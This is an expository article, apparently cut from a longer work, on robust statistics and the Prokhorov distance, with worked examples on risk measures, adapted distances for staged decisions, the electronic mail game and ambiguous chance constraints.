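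Huber then looked for the estimator of a centre with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples over all symmetric H. When P is normal, the hardest Q in the set is normal in the middle and has exponential tails, and the best estimator for this Q is also the best for the whole set. It resembles the mean, except that an observation more than k from the estimate counts as if it were exactly k away, where k depends on ε.

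Hampel shows the effect on ten numbers from 1905, the extra hours of sleep that patients got from one drug compared with another. Textbooks had long used these numbers as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, which is larger than seven of the ten values, and it falls to 1.24 without the 4.6. For all ten values, the median is 1.30 and a variant of Huber's estimator gives 1.38.

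### Rounding as well as gross errors

Huber's model does not cover rounding. Every Q in it lies within total variation ε of P, but rounding normal data, like rounding demand, produces a distribution at total variation 1 from the original.

Hampel lists three ways in which data depart from a model: some records are grossly wrong, all records are rounded or grouped, and the model itself may be only an approximation, for example one suggested by the central limit theorem. He regards rounding as usually the least harmful, but it can still invalidate a theorem. If data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest of n observations misses θ by only about θ/n on average, which is far more precise than most estimators. With a million observations the error should be about a millionth of θ, but if the records have two decimals, the largest one cannot estimate θ that precisely.

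The Prokhorov distance allows for all three departures. A ball of radius ε around P contains everything in Huber's model with the same ε, because draws from P and (1 − ε)P + εH can be paired so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. The ball also contains any rounded version of P if the rounding moves no value by more than ε. When P is normal, it contains the rescaled binomial distribution for a large enough number of tosses. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) therefore bases its definitions on this distance, and Huber's 1981 book has a chapter on the distance and the weak convergence it measures.

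In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel calls the Prokhorov distance somewhat awkward and says that one can very often forget it and simplify. He describes Huber's 1964 model as "theoretically too narrow in scope", but adds that it captures the most important deviations and that its solutions also work well in the more general setting.

### Qualitative robustness

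An estimate is itself random, because it depends on which data happen to turn up. Let Tₙ be an estimator for samples of size n, and let Lₙ(P) be the distribution of its value when the data are n independent draws from P. The estimator is qualitatively robust at P if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every distribution Q and every sample size n,

Prokhorov(P, Q) ≤ δ implies Prokhorov(Lₙ(P), Lₙ(Q)) ≤ ε.

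The distance on the left is between the distributions of single data points, and the one on the right is between the distributions of the estimates. Many later authors require the implication only for n above some n₀.

The same δ has to work for all sample sizes. Without this requirement, even the mean would count as robust. If P and Q are within δ of each other, some coupling keeps each pair within δ except with probability at most δ. If n pairs are drawn independently from this coupling, all of them are within δ except with probability at most nδ, and whenever they all are, the two sample means are also within δ. So the distributions of the means are at most nδ apart, which is small for any fixed n if δ is small enough. But δ would have to shrink as n grows, and in practice collecting more data does not improve their quality.

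Many estimators apply a fixed rule T to the empirical distribution. T is the expected value for the mean and the 0.5-quantile for the median. Hampel proved that the estimator is robust if T is weakly continuous, meaning that T(Pₙ) converges to T(P) whenever Pₙ converges weakly to P. This is because the empirical distribution of a large sample from Q lies within δ of Q with high probability, and for numerical data one sample size is large enough for all Q at once. If Q is within δ of P, the empirical distribution is then within 2δ of P, so by continuity the estimate is near T(P) with high probability, whether the data come from P or from Q. For the finitely many smaller sample sizes, the argument with n coupled pairs is enough.

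The converse also holds for estimators that converge to T(Q) for every Q near P. In large samples, Lₙ(P) is close to a point mass at T(P), and Lₙ(Q) is close to one at T(Q). Two point masses are close only if their positions are, so if the estimator is robust, T must be continuous at P.

### The mean and the median

Hampel points out that the mean is nowhere continuous. If we move a share δ of the mass of any P with a finite mean to a value t, the new distribution is within Prokhorov distance δ of P, but the mean changes by roughly δt, which can be arbitrarily large. With t = 2/δ, the mean rises by about 2. In large samples, the sample means from the two distributions then settle about 2 apart, so the Prokhorov distance between the distributions of these sample means approaches 1, its maximum, however small δ is.

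Quantiles behave differently. Write q_P(α) for the α-quantile of P. If P and Q are within δ, Lévy's inequalities between their distribution functions give

q_P(α − δ) − δ ≤ q_Q(α) ≤ q_P(α + δ) + δ.

For demand that is uniform between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the median of Q must lie between 0.48 and 0.52, wherever the stray 1% of the mass goes. As δ goes to 0, both bounds converge to the median of P if P has only one median. If P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, every number between 0 and 1 is a median. Moving a tiny share of the mass from one point to the other then makes the median 0 or 1, depending on the direction, so the median is not robust at such a P either.

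For exactly normal data, the median is less precise than the mean, whose variance in large samples is only about 64% of the median's. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, calculates that when some of the data come from Tukey's wider distribution, the median becomes the more precise of the two from about 10% contamination and is 13% more precise at 15% contamination. If the contaminating distribution has no finite variance, any share of it makes the variance of the mean infinite. The median, by contrast, can shift only a limited distance. If 10% of normal data are moved to the worst possible place, the median m satisfies 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ is the normal distribution function, so it moves by only 0.14 standard deviations.

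Robustness in this sense is a yes-or-no property at small δ. For larger contamination, Hampel defined the breakdown point, roughly the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate completely unreliable. It is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. For a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the observations at each end, it equals that share. He also introduced the influence curve, the rate at which an estimate changes as one adds a very small share of mass at a given point. *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation under Cellwise and Casewise Contamination* (2026), which treats data with errors in single entries or whole rows, still proves that its estimators have bounded influence curves and are qualitatively robust. The first property protects against infinitesimal gross errors, and the second against finite changes in the distribution.

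### Tests between two neighbourhoods

The same neighbourhoods are also used in hypothesis testing. When two distributions P₀ and P₁ are known exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best test between them compares the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under P₁ divided by their probability under P₀, with a threshold. When the distributions are known only roughly, each hypothesis becomes a neighbourhood, and a minimax test is one whose worst error probability over the neighbourhoods is smallest. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, proved that under a certain condition one can choose a fixed distribution from each neighbourhood so that the ordinary Neyman–Pearson test between the two is minimax.

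The condition concerns w(A), the largest probability that any distribution in the neighbourhood gives to the event A. The statistician Andreas Buja notes that this function describes the neighbourhood completely and is easier to handle. Huber and Strassen require that

w(A ∪ B) + w(A ∩ B) ≤ w(A) + w(B).

For a Prokhorov ball of radius ε around P, the largest probability that any distribution in the ball can give a non-empty closed set A is w(A) = min(P(A^ε) + ε, 1), where A^ε is the ε-neighbourhood of A. This function satisfies w(A ∪ B) + w(A ∩ B) ≤ w(A) + w(B), because the ε-neighbourhood of A ∪ B is the union of the two ε-neighbourhoods, and that of A ∩ B lies inside their intersection. For Huber's contamination model, the resulting minimax test caps each observation's likelihood ratio from above and below, so no single observation can decide the outcome by itself.

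### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks also calculate summaries of data, some of which determine how much capital they must hold. A risk measure assigns one number to the distribution of a portfolio's losses. Value at risk at the 95% level is the 0.95-quantile of the loss. Expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which equals the average of the quantiles above the 0.95-quantile.

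In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) asked which of these measures pass Hampel's test when a bank estimates them from past losses. They used the Lévy distance, which, like the Prokhorov distance, describes weak convergence on the real line. They also let the user restrict the test to a set of plausible distributions, because even the sample mean fails a test against every possible perturbation.

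Value at risk is robust in Hampel's sense at any distribution where the quantile is unique, but expected shortfall is not robust at any distribution, even if the perturbed distributions must all have a finite mean.

For a concrete case, let losses follow the uniform distribution Q on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q′ replace 2% of it with the value 50:

Q′ = 0.98 Q + 0.02 × (point mass at 50).

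As with the misrecorded demands, the Prokhorov distance and total variation both equal the replaced share, here 0.02. The 0.95-quantile is 0.95 under Q and about 0.97 under Q′, where it is the x with 0.98x = 0.95.

The expected shortfall of Q is the average of the numbers from 0.95 to 1, or 0.975. Under Q′ the worst 5% consist of the 2% at 50 and another 3% with an average of about 0.985, so

expected shortfall = (0.02 × 50 + 0.03 × 0.985) / 0.05 ≈ 20.6.

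If the stray value were 5,000 instead of 50, the distance and the quantile would not change, but expected shortfall would rise to about 2,000.

Hampel's definition concerns the distribution of the estimates. Suppose the bank has 100 past losses and estimates expected shortfall as the average of the five largest. Under Q this estimate is always below 1. Under Q′ it is about 10.8 if the sample contains one stray value and about 20.6 if it contains two, and 13% of samples contain none. The two distributions of the estimate are therefore at least 0.87 apart, although the loss distributions are only 0.02 apart. The sixth-largest loss, which estimates the quantile, stays below 1 under Q′ in 98% of samples.

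Cont and colleagues saw the same contrast in 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at the French bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, value at risk was $8.887 million and expected shortfall was $9.291 million. Adding one scenario with a very large loss moves value at risk from the eleventh-largest of the old losses to the tenth-largest, however large the new loss is. Expected shortfall is roughly the average of the ten largest losses, so a new loss of $20 million raises it by about 12%, and one of $200 million roughly triples it.

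The result also depends on how the bank estimates the distribution. A common shortcut is to assume that gains and losses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and to estimate only its standard deviation. Value at risk at the 95% level is then 1.645 times the root mean square of the losses. This gives 0.95 under Q, which happens to be right, but 11.7 under Q′. The effect of one additional observation on this estimate grows with the square of its size, so value at risk from a fitted normal curve is more fragile than expected shortfall from the raw data.

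Cont and colleagues propose a robust alternative that averages the quantiles over a range that excludes the largest losses. With the range from 0.95 to 0.98, this average is 0.965 under Q and 0.985 under Q′. They note that if the part left out is smaller than 1/n, the estimate cannot be distinguished from ordinary expected shortfall on a sample of size n. One formula can therefore count as robust and another not, even if they give practically the same number on a bank's actual data, because robustness depends on what happens as n grows.

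| Measure | Under Q | Under Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 0.975 | 20.6 |
| Average of quantiles from 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.985 |
| Value at risk, 95%, from a fitted normal curve | 0.95 | 11.7 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 0.99 | 50 |

The last row shows that a quantile can pass Hampel's test and still tolerate few wrong values. The 0.99-quantile is robust at Q because small enough changes in Q move it only a little, but its breakdown point is 1%, so the changes must involve less than 1% of the mass. The breakdown point of the 0.95-quantile is 5%. If raw data usually contain 5–10% wrong values, as Hampel thought, neither quantile would be safe to use on them.

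### Why closeness does not control unbounded losses

Expected shortfall is not robust, for the same reason as the mean. The Prokhorov distance limits how much mass moves far but not how far it moves, so the bound (L + M)ε needs a finite range M. A smaller radius does not help, because every ball with a positive radius contains distributions with an infinite mean.

The argument also works in reverse. For any distribution, we can move all the mass beyond some large value to 0, and if that value is large enough, the new distribution is as close to the original in Prokhorov distance as we like. A weakly continuous risk measure must therefore give nearly the same result with or without the far tail.

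Closeness does control the mean if one also knows something about the tails. Suppose X and Y are paired so that they lie within ε of each other except with probability ε, and let a and b be their root mean squares. The pairs within ε contribute at most ε to the difference between the means. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the other pairs contribute at most √ε times the root mean square of X − Y, which is at most a + b. Therefore

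|E[X] − E[Y]| ≤ ε + √ε (a + b).

For Q and Q′, ε = 0.02, a = 0.58 and b = 7.09, so the bound is 1.11. The means are 0.5 and 1.49, so the true difference is 0.99. In general, if the shopkeeper knows an upper limit on the root mean square of demand, a small Prokhorov distance does guarantee a small difference in means.

### Degrees of robustness

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that Hampel's test is the wrong one for risk. Two loss distributions can be close in the Prokhorov distance yet have completely different tails, and the financial crisis had shown that misjudging the tail can lead people to underestimate risk dramatically. They also object to the sharp division into robust and non-robust measures, because it puts the ordinary mean in the same class as measures far more sensitive to extreme losses.

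They keep the Prokhorov distance for comparing the estimates but use a stricter one for comparing the loss distributions:

d_ψ(P, Q) = Prokhorov(P, Q) + |E_P[ψ] − E_Q[ψ]|.

The weight function ψ determines how much the tails matter. If ψ is constant, the second term vanishes and the test is Hampel's. With ψ(x) = |x|, the distance between Q and Q′ is 0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01, and moving the stray value to 5,000 raises it to about 100. Q′ is then no longer a small perturbation of Q, so a risk measure can react to it and still count as robust.

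With ψ(x) = |x|, convergence in d_ψ is the same as convergence in the Wasserstein distance, and expected shortfall is continuous with respect to it. Expected shortfall at the 95% level averages the quantiles of the worst 5%, while the Wasserstein distance averages the absolute differences between quantiles over all levels, so expected shortfall can change by at most 1/0.05 = 20 times the Wasserstein distance. The distance between Q and Q′ is 0.99, so the limit is 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, and the actual change is 19.6.

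The test applies only within sets of distributions with thin tails, meaning that the part of E[ψ] that comes from values of ψ above a threshold goes to 0 uniformly across the set as the threshold rises. Without this condition, the set could contain ever rarer and larger losses, and no single sample size would be large enough to estimate all of them.

Krätschmer and colleagues grade risk measures by finding the smallest p at which a measure passes with the weight function |x|^p/p. The index of qualitative robustness is 1 divided by this p. It is infinite for a measure that passes Hampel's test and 0 for one that fails at every p. The index is at most 1 for convex risk measures, for which the risk of a mixture of two positions never exceeds the same mixture of their risks.

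- The mean and expected shortfall have index 1.
- A measure that adds to the expected loss a multiple of the p-th root of the p-th moment of the losses beyond it has index 1/p.
- The entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(β × loss)], has index 0, because it can be infinite even if every power of the loss has a finite mean.

*Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing* (2012) applies the same idea to dependent data, such as a series in which observations far apart in time are nearly independent. One measure is more robust than another if it passes under every distance that the other does, and under at least one more.

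In this ranking, expected shortfall is less robust than value at risk but still has some robustness. A bank cannot work out from the ranking how large an error to expect from a given number of bad records. For that it needs a bound like the factor of 20 above and an estimate of how large the bad records can be.

### Measures that react to rare large losses

Hampel did not recommend robust methods for every purpose. They describe the bulk of the data, and he gives incomes as a case where they do not apply. The average income of a population has to include the few very large incomes, and Hampel sees no remedy except to take great care with the tail and otherwise to "hope and pray". Rare large losses must likewise be included when a bank works out how much capital it needs.

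A loan that loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise has a value at risk of 0 at the 95% level. Two independent loans of this kind lose something with probability 7.8%, so their combined value at risk is 100. Value at risk thus fails subadditivity, the requirement that the combined risk of two positions not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall at the same level is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, less than the sum of 160, so it reflects the benefit of diversification.

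Cont and colleagues show that subadditivity and Hampel's robustness are incompatible for every measure that is a weighted average of quantiles. Subadditivity holds only if the weight never falls as losses get worse, while robustness requires the weight to be zero near the largest losses, so a weight with both properties would be zero everywhere. They would rather give up subadditivity, citing Danielsson and colleagues, who found value at risk to be subadditive in most practical applications, and Ibragimov and Walden, who showed that diversification can increase the danger when risks are very heavy-tailed. For such risks, a measure under which diversification never increases risk would be misleading.

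The comparison changes again when a bank uses the measure to choose its portfolio. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds that in many simple optimisation problems value at risk generally leads to non-robust solutions, while expected shortfall generally leads to robust ones. Value at risk is unstable only at exceptional distributions, but minimising it can lead a bank to choose one of them. In the loan example, a bank that minimises value at risk has no reason to avoid a loss of 100 as long as its probability stays below 5%. If the model puts the probability at 4.9% and the truth is 5.1%, the Prokhorov distance between the two distributions is 0.002, but value at risk jumps from 0 to 100. Expected shortfall rises from 98 to 100.

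Neither expected shortfall nor value at risk shows whether a recorded loss of 50 is real. If it is a misplaced decimal point, expected shortfall makes the bank hold far too much capital. If it is real, value at risk at the 95% level does not reflect a 2% chance of a loss fifty times the usual maximum. Hampel's advice for other data, to set outliers aside and examine them separately instead of just deleting them, also applies here.

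Regulators did not follow the robustness argument in full. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed to move from value at risk to expected shortfall for market risk. According to Wang's slides, *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*, the committee asked in its consultation what would constrain such a move, including the difficulty of backtesting, or checking forecasts against later losses. To backtest value at risk at the 95% level, a bank can check whether losses exceeded the forecast on about one day in twenty. Expected shortfall also depends on how large the losses were on those days, and opponents of the move argued that this is much harder to check.

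The resulting rules differ. According to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, Basel IV uses both value at risk and expected shortfall, the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use value at risk, and the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall.

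## From 1981: decisions taken in stages, and what the distance misses

So far the shopkeeper and the bank have each made one decision and then seen the outcome, but many decisions come in stages. A trader adjusts a position every day, and a shopkeeper can reorder on Tuesday after seeing Monday's sales. The model is then a distribution over whole paths, and the Prokhorov distance applies to it unchanged. But two processes can be very close in this distance and still require different decisions, because the distance doesn't account for when information arrives.

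### A bet after a hint

Consider a process with two values, X₁ and then X₂. Under P, X₁ is always 0 and X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under Q, X₂ has the same distribution, but X₁ is +0.01 if X₂ will be +1, and −0.01 if X₂ will be −1.

Let the distance between two paths be the sum of their gaps in the two periods. If we pair each path of P with the path of Q that has the same X₂, every pair is 0.01 apart, so the Prokhorov distance is at most 0.01. It is exactly 0.01 because no path of P is closer than that to any path of Q. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.01.

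Suppose an agent sees X₁, stakes an amount a between −1 and 1, and receives a·X₂. Under P, X₁ carries no information and every stake earns 0 on average. Under Q, the agent stakes 1 after +0.01 and −1 after −0.01, and earns 1 every time. If X₁ were ±0.000001 under Q instead of ±0.01, the distance would be a millionth, but the agent would still earn 1 under Q and 0 on average under P.

The bound (L + M)ε still holds for each fixed function of the path. Here the payoff is a(X₁)·X₂, so the function includes the agent's strategy. To earn 1 under Q, the agent must change the stake from −1 to 1 as X₁ moves from −0.01 to 0.01, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. Smaller hints require steeper strategies, so no single L covers them all. If the stake could change by at most 5 times the change in X₁, the agent would earn at most 0.05 under Q. The Prokhorov distance is a fair guide for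 an agent who cannot measure X₁ finely or cannot react sharply to it.

Total variation does protect the agent, because its bound covers every strategy and the distance between P and Q is 1. But merely rounding the data also gives a distance of 1.

In finance, P and Q differ drastically. Let X₁ be the price at which a trader can buy or sell an asset, and X₂ its price a day later. Under P the trader cannot gain on average, whereas Q allows arbitrage, a profit with no risk of loss. In *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance*, Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019) use a two-period example of this kind to argue that neither the Lévy–Prokhorov distance nor the usual Wasserstein distance suits hedging problems. They note that, under these distances, there are models with arbitrarily high arbitrage close to financially sensible ones, even if the trader's positions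 are limited.

Any process has such neighbours. We can construct one by keeping the first six decimals of the process's first value and replacing the later decimals with a code for the rest of the path. No path moves by more than a millionth, but anyone who can read the first value precisely enough knows the rest of the path.

Recorded data have this defect even if no one plants a code. Suppose the shopkeeper records Monday's and Tuesday's demand for many weeks, and Monday's demand has a continuous distribution. No two weeks then have the same Monday demand, so under the empirical distribution Monday's demand determines Tuesday's exactly. This remains true however many weeks she records, even though the empirical distribution of the pairs converges to the true one in Prokhorov distance. If she took the empirical distribution literally, she would believe that she could always predict Tuesday's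 demand perfectly from Monday's.

### Couplings that cannot look ahead

Probabilists call a strategy *adapted* if it uses only what has happened so far. *Adapted transport inequalities in continuous time* (2026) credits David Aldous (1981), Hoover and Keisler (1984) and Martin Hellwig (1996) with observing that weak convergence ignores the flow of information.

Aldous's remedy was to compare processes together with their forecasts, where the forecast at each time is the conditional distribution of the whole path given the values so far. After the first period, the forecast under P still gives +1 and −1 equal chances, while the forecast under Q gives one of them probability 1. The Prokhorov distance between a forecast under P and one under Q is 1/2, however small the hint, so the two processes are no longer close. The economist Hellwig compared the joint distribution of the values so far and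 the forecast of the remaining ones. His *Sequential decisions under uncertainty and the maximum theorem* (1996) uses this comparison to ensure that optimal behaviour varies continuously with the process.

Another remedy restricts the couplings. In the coupling of P and Q above, one has to know X₂ already to produce the first value of Q from a path of P, which Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues say "almost seems like cheating". A coupling of two processes X and Y is causal from X to Y if, given the values of X up to time t, the values of Y up to time t do not depend on the later values of X. It is bicausal if the same also holds from Y to X. The coupling above is causal from Q to P, because the first value under P is always 0 and can be produced without knowing the future, but it is not causal from P to Q.

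The adapted Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between coupled paths over all bicausal couplings. Georg Pflug introduced it in 2009 as the nested distance, because the calculation works backwards, placing the distance for later stages inside the one for earlier stages. In the second period of P and Q, a bicausal coupling must pair a value that is already certain with one that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The two values are equal half the time and 2 apart otherwise, so the average gap is 1. Adding the first-period gap of 0.01 gives an adapted Wasserstein distance of 1.01, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary one. Allowing only bicausal couplings in the Prokhorov distance raises it from 0.01 to 0.5.

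The restriction to bicausal couplings gives the agent a guarantee for this bet. Suppose some bicausal coupling of P and Q has average distance W, and the agent faces P but knows a good strategy for Q. After seeing X₁, she can draw Y₁ from the coupling without knowing X₂, and stake the amount a that she would have staked under Q after seeing Y₁. Since her stake is at most 1, her payoff a·X₂ differs from the payoff a·Y₂ that she would have had under Q by at most |X₂ − Y₂|. On average she therefore does at most W worse than under Q. The same argument works in the other direction, so the best average payoffs under P and Q differ by at most W. Here they differ by 1, and W is 1.01.

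Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for hedging. A trader has sold a contract whose payout changes by at most L times the change in the price path. Under the model P, some trading strategy with positions of at most k always covers the payout. If Q is the true model instead, there is a strategy with the same starting capital whose average uncovered loss is at most 6(k + L) times the adapted distance between P and Q. This strategy may differ from the original one, so the bound describes a trader who notices the error and adjusts. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues also prove a looser bound for a trader who keeps the original strategy, provided that strategy reacts smoothly to prices. If P and Q are both Brownian models, their adapted distance is the difference between their volatilities.

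Planning over many stages usually requires a simpler model, because nobody can optimise over all possible paths. Planners use a scenario tree, in which each history branches into finitely many possible next values. Pflug and Pichler (2026), in *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes*, bound the adapted distance between a process and its tree by adding up the errors made at each stage. If εₜ is the error in the conditional distributions at stage t, and κₜ measures how strongly differences between histories carry over into that stage, the bound for three stages is

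ε₁κ₂κ₃ + ε₂κ₃ + ε₃.

With errors of 0.01 at each stage, this gives 0.03 if every κ is 1, and 0.07 if every κ is 2. One of their constructions draws several successors from the conditional distribution at every branching point, rather than whole paths. This avoids the problem with the shopkeeper's records, where every Monday was followed by only one Tuesday, but it makes the tree large. Even with the best choice of branches, halving the error at a stage with m-dimensional outcomes takes about 2ᵐ times as many branches.

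### Agreement between the remedies

Researchers in probability, economics and operations research developed these remedies largely independently. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues proved in *All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (2019) that the remedies all give the same notion of convergence for processes with finitely many periods. If a sequence of processes converges to a limit in Aldous's sense, in Hellwig's sense or in adapted Wasserstein distance, it also converges to that limit in the other two. This holds when the distance between outcomes is bounded. Otherwise the moments must also converge, as with the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

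The theorem also covers optimal stopping, in which someone watches a process and decides when to stop. Suppose the agent can take 0 after the first period or wait and take X₂. Under P she gets 0 on average either way. Under Q she waits only after +0.01, so she gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1/2. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues show that adapted convergence is the weakest kind under which the best achievable result converges in every stopping problem with bounded continuous rewards. With only one period, nothing can be learned in time to act on it, and adapted convergence is the same as ordinary convergence. According to *The geometry of the adapted Bures–Wasserstein space* (2026), it is strictly stronger with two or more.

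The theorem concerns which sequences converge, so the distances can still take different values for the same two processes. Other distances can be restricted in the same way. For total variation, *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) shows that the best bicausal coupling is greedy, meaning that at each stage it keeps the two paths equal with the highest probability the two conditional distributions allow.

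### The electronic mail game

In a game, a player has to forecast the other players' actions as well as the state of the world, and those actions depend on what the other players know. A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the unknown state. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over the state and the other players' first-order beliefs, and so on. Economists call this infinite sequence of beliefs the player's type. Since each belief is a probability distribution, we can compare two types by the Prokhorov distance between their beliefs at each order.

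Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that agreement at many orders may not be enough. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, use a version in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who does not invest gets 0. An investor's payoff depends on the state and on the other player:

| State | Other player invests | Other player does not invest |
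|---|---|---|
| Bad | −2 | −2 |
| Good | 1 | −2 |

If it is common knowledge that the state is good, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on, it is reasonable for both to invest, since each gets 1. It is also reasonable for neither to invest, because a player who invests alone loses 2.

Now suppose only Player 1 learns the state, which is bad with a small probability α. If it is good, her computer sends an e-mail to Player 2, his computer sends back a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability α, and the exchange stops at the first loss. With α = 0.01, the computers send about a hundred messages on average when the state is good. Each player sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

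Neither player ever invests. The argument goes up the chain one step at a time:

- If Player 1 learns that the state is bad, she does not invest.
- If Player 2 receives no message, either the state is bad, which had probability α, or the state is good and the first message got lost, which had probability (1 − α)α. The bad state is the likelier explanation, with probability 1/(2 − α). Investing would earn him at most 1 × (1 − α)/(2 − α) − 2 × 1/(2 − α) = −(1 + α)/(2 − α), which is less than −1/2.
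- If Player 1 knows that the state is good but receives no confirmation, either her message or the reply got lost. Her own message is the likelier one, again with probability 1/(2 − α), because the reply could get lost only if her message had arrived. In that case Player 2 does not invest, so investing again loses her more than 1/2 on average.

The same calculation applies at each later step. A player who misses a confirmation thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other player is one step further back, where players do not invest. After fifty messages, both players know that the state is good, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still do not invest.

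As the number of messages grows, each player's beliefs match those under common knowledge up to higher and higher orders, so the Prokhorov distance between the two at any fixed order is eventually 0. But the players' behaviour does not approach what common knowledge allows, because the beliefs always differ at some higher order.

### Closeness of types

Dekel and colleagues defined closeness of types by behaviour. They repeatedly remove any action for which, whatever the player may still reasonably expect the other player to do, some alternative would give her an expected payoff more than ε higher. They call the surviving actions ε-rationalizable. For a given game and action, each type has a smallest ε at which the action survives. A sequence of types converges strategically to a limit type if, for every action in every game, this smallest ε converges to its value for the limit type.

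In the e-mail game, the smallest ε for investing is 0 under common knowledge but at least (1 + α)/(2 − α) after any finite number of messages, so the types do not converge strategically. Dekel and colleagues prove that if an action is rationalizable for every type in a sequence, and the beliefs converge at each order, the action is also rationalizable for the limit. But an action that is rationalizable in the limit may not be rationalizable at any step before it. The e-mail game is not a rare exception, since Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed that, in games with sufficiently rich payoffs, small changes to beliefs at very high orders can make any one of a type's rationalizable actions the only one.

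An analyst cannot tell from a definition based on behaviour which beliefs to check. In *Uniform topologies on types*, Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010) gave a condition on the beliefs themselves. They take the supremum of the Prokhorov distances between two types at every order. At each order, they count two pairs of state and opponent's belief as close only if the states are the same and the opponent's beliefs are close at the order below.

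In the e-mail game, a Player 2 who has received nothing gives the bad state probability 1/(2 − α), so that is his distance from common knowledge at the first order. A Player 1 who lacks the first confirmation gives the same probability to facing this Player 2, so her distance is the same at the second order. Each further message moves the gap up one order without changing its size. With α = 0.01, the gap is about 0.5025 whether one message has been sent or a thousand.

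If all payoffs lie between −M and M, and two types are within δ at every order, then any action that is rationalizable for one is 4Mδ-rationalizable for the other, in every game. The proof is by induction on the order. Except with probability about δ, the two types' forecasts can be paired so that the state is the same and the opponents are within δ of each other. By the previous step, such opponents have nearly the same rationalizable actions. The remaining probability δ can change the expected payoff difference between two actions by at most 4Mδ, because that difference always lies between −2M and 2M. Unlike the bound for a single decision, this one has no Lipschitz constant, because closeness here requires the state to be identical.

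Chen and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a type belongs to a model with finitely many types, any sequence that converges to it strategically also converges in their distance. This can fail for infinite models, and the distance is then stricter than strategic convergence requires.

Chen and colleagues also showed that, in general, no single finite model yields nearly the same behaviour as a given type in all games at once. Dekel and colleagues had shown that some finite model does so for any type and any given game, which seems to justify the small models economists normally use. But the model may have to change with the game, which matters for someone who is still designing the game, such as an auctioneer choosing the rules.

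In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) compare information structures before the players receive their information. Two structures are close if, with high probability, it is approximately common knowledge that the players' beliefs are close. An event is approximately common knowledge if everyone gives it a probability near 1, gives a probability near 1 to everyone doing so, and so on. This is the weakest notion of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes change continuously in every game. Ordinary weak convergence is enough when there is a single player, when the players' information is independent or perfectly correlated, or when the set of possible types is fixed and finite.

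The result of the e-mail game also depends on the players having something to gain from coordination. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2019), in *Value-based distance between the information structures*, measure the gap between two information structures by the largest difference they can make to the value of a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player is very likely to be nearly sure of the true state, the value is nearly the same as if the state were public. The e-mail exchange meets this condition when α is small, so in a zero-sum game the missing confirmations would hardly matter. Higher-order beliefs can still matter in such games. Gensbittel and colleagues construct a sequence of information structures in which the n-th agrees with all later ones on the first n orders of belief, yet any two differ by at least a fixed amount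 in the value of some zero-sum game.

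## From 2006: constraints that must hold for every nearby distribution

Many decisions come with a requirement that may fail now and then. A shopkeeper may accept running out of stock on at most 5% of days, and an engineer may accept a reservoir that overflows in at most 1% of years. Operations researchers call such a requirement a chance constraint, an idea that goes back to Abraham Charnes and William Cooper in 1959. A decision x satisfies it if

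P(the outcome violates the requirement, given x) ≤ α,

where α is the tolerated probability, and the aim is usually to find the cheapest x that does so. If the shopkeeper's model P of daily demand, in thousands of units, is uniform between 0 and 1, and α = 0.05, the smallest order that satisfies the constraint is 0.95.

If the model is slightly wrong, the true probability of running out can be far above 5%. A violation is a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, and a small Prokhorov distance does not limit how much the expected value of such a loss can change. In 2006 Erdoğan and Iyengar therefore studied a stricter requirement, the ambiguous chance constraint, which requires the probability of a violation to be at most α under every distribution within Prokhorov distance r of the model P.

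### Reducing all nearby distributions to one

Checking the requirement for every distribution in the ball looks impossible, but Strassen's theorem reduces it to one condition on P. Let Q be any distribution within r of P. Since draws from P and Q can be paired to lie within r of each other except with probability at most r,

Q(violation) ≤ r + P(some outcome within r of the draw is a violation).

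The ambiguous constraint therefore holds whenever

P(some outcome within r of the draw is a violation) ≤ α − r.

The coupling has two effects here. It enlarges the set of outcomes that count as violations, and it lowers the tolerated probability.

With α = 0.05 and r = 0.02, the enlarged constraint may fail with probability at most 0.03. If the shopkeeper orders x, any demand above x − 0.02 counts as a failure. Under the uniform model, this has probability at most 0.03 when x − 0.02 ≥ 0.97, so she orders 0.99 instead of 0.95.

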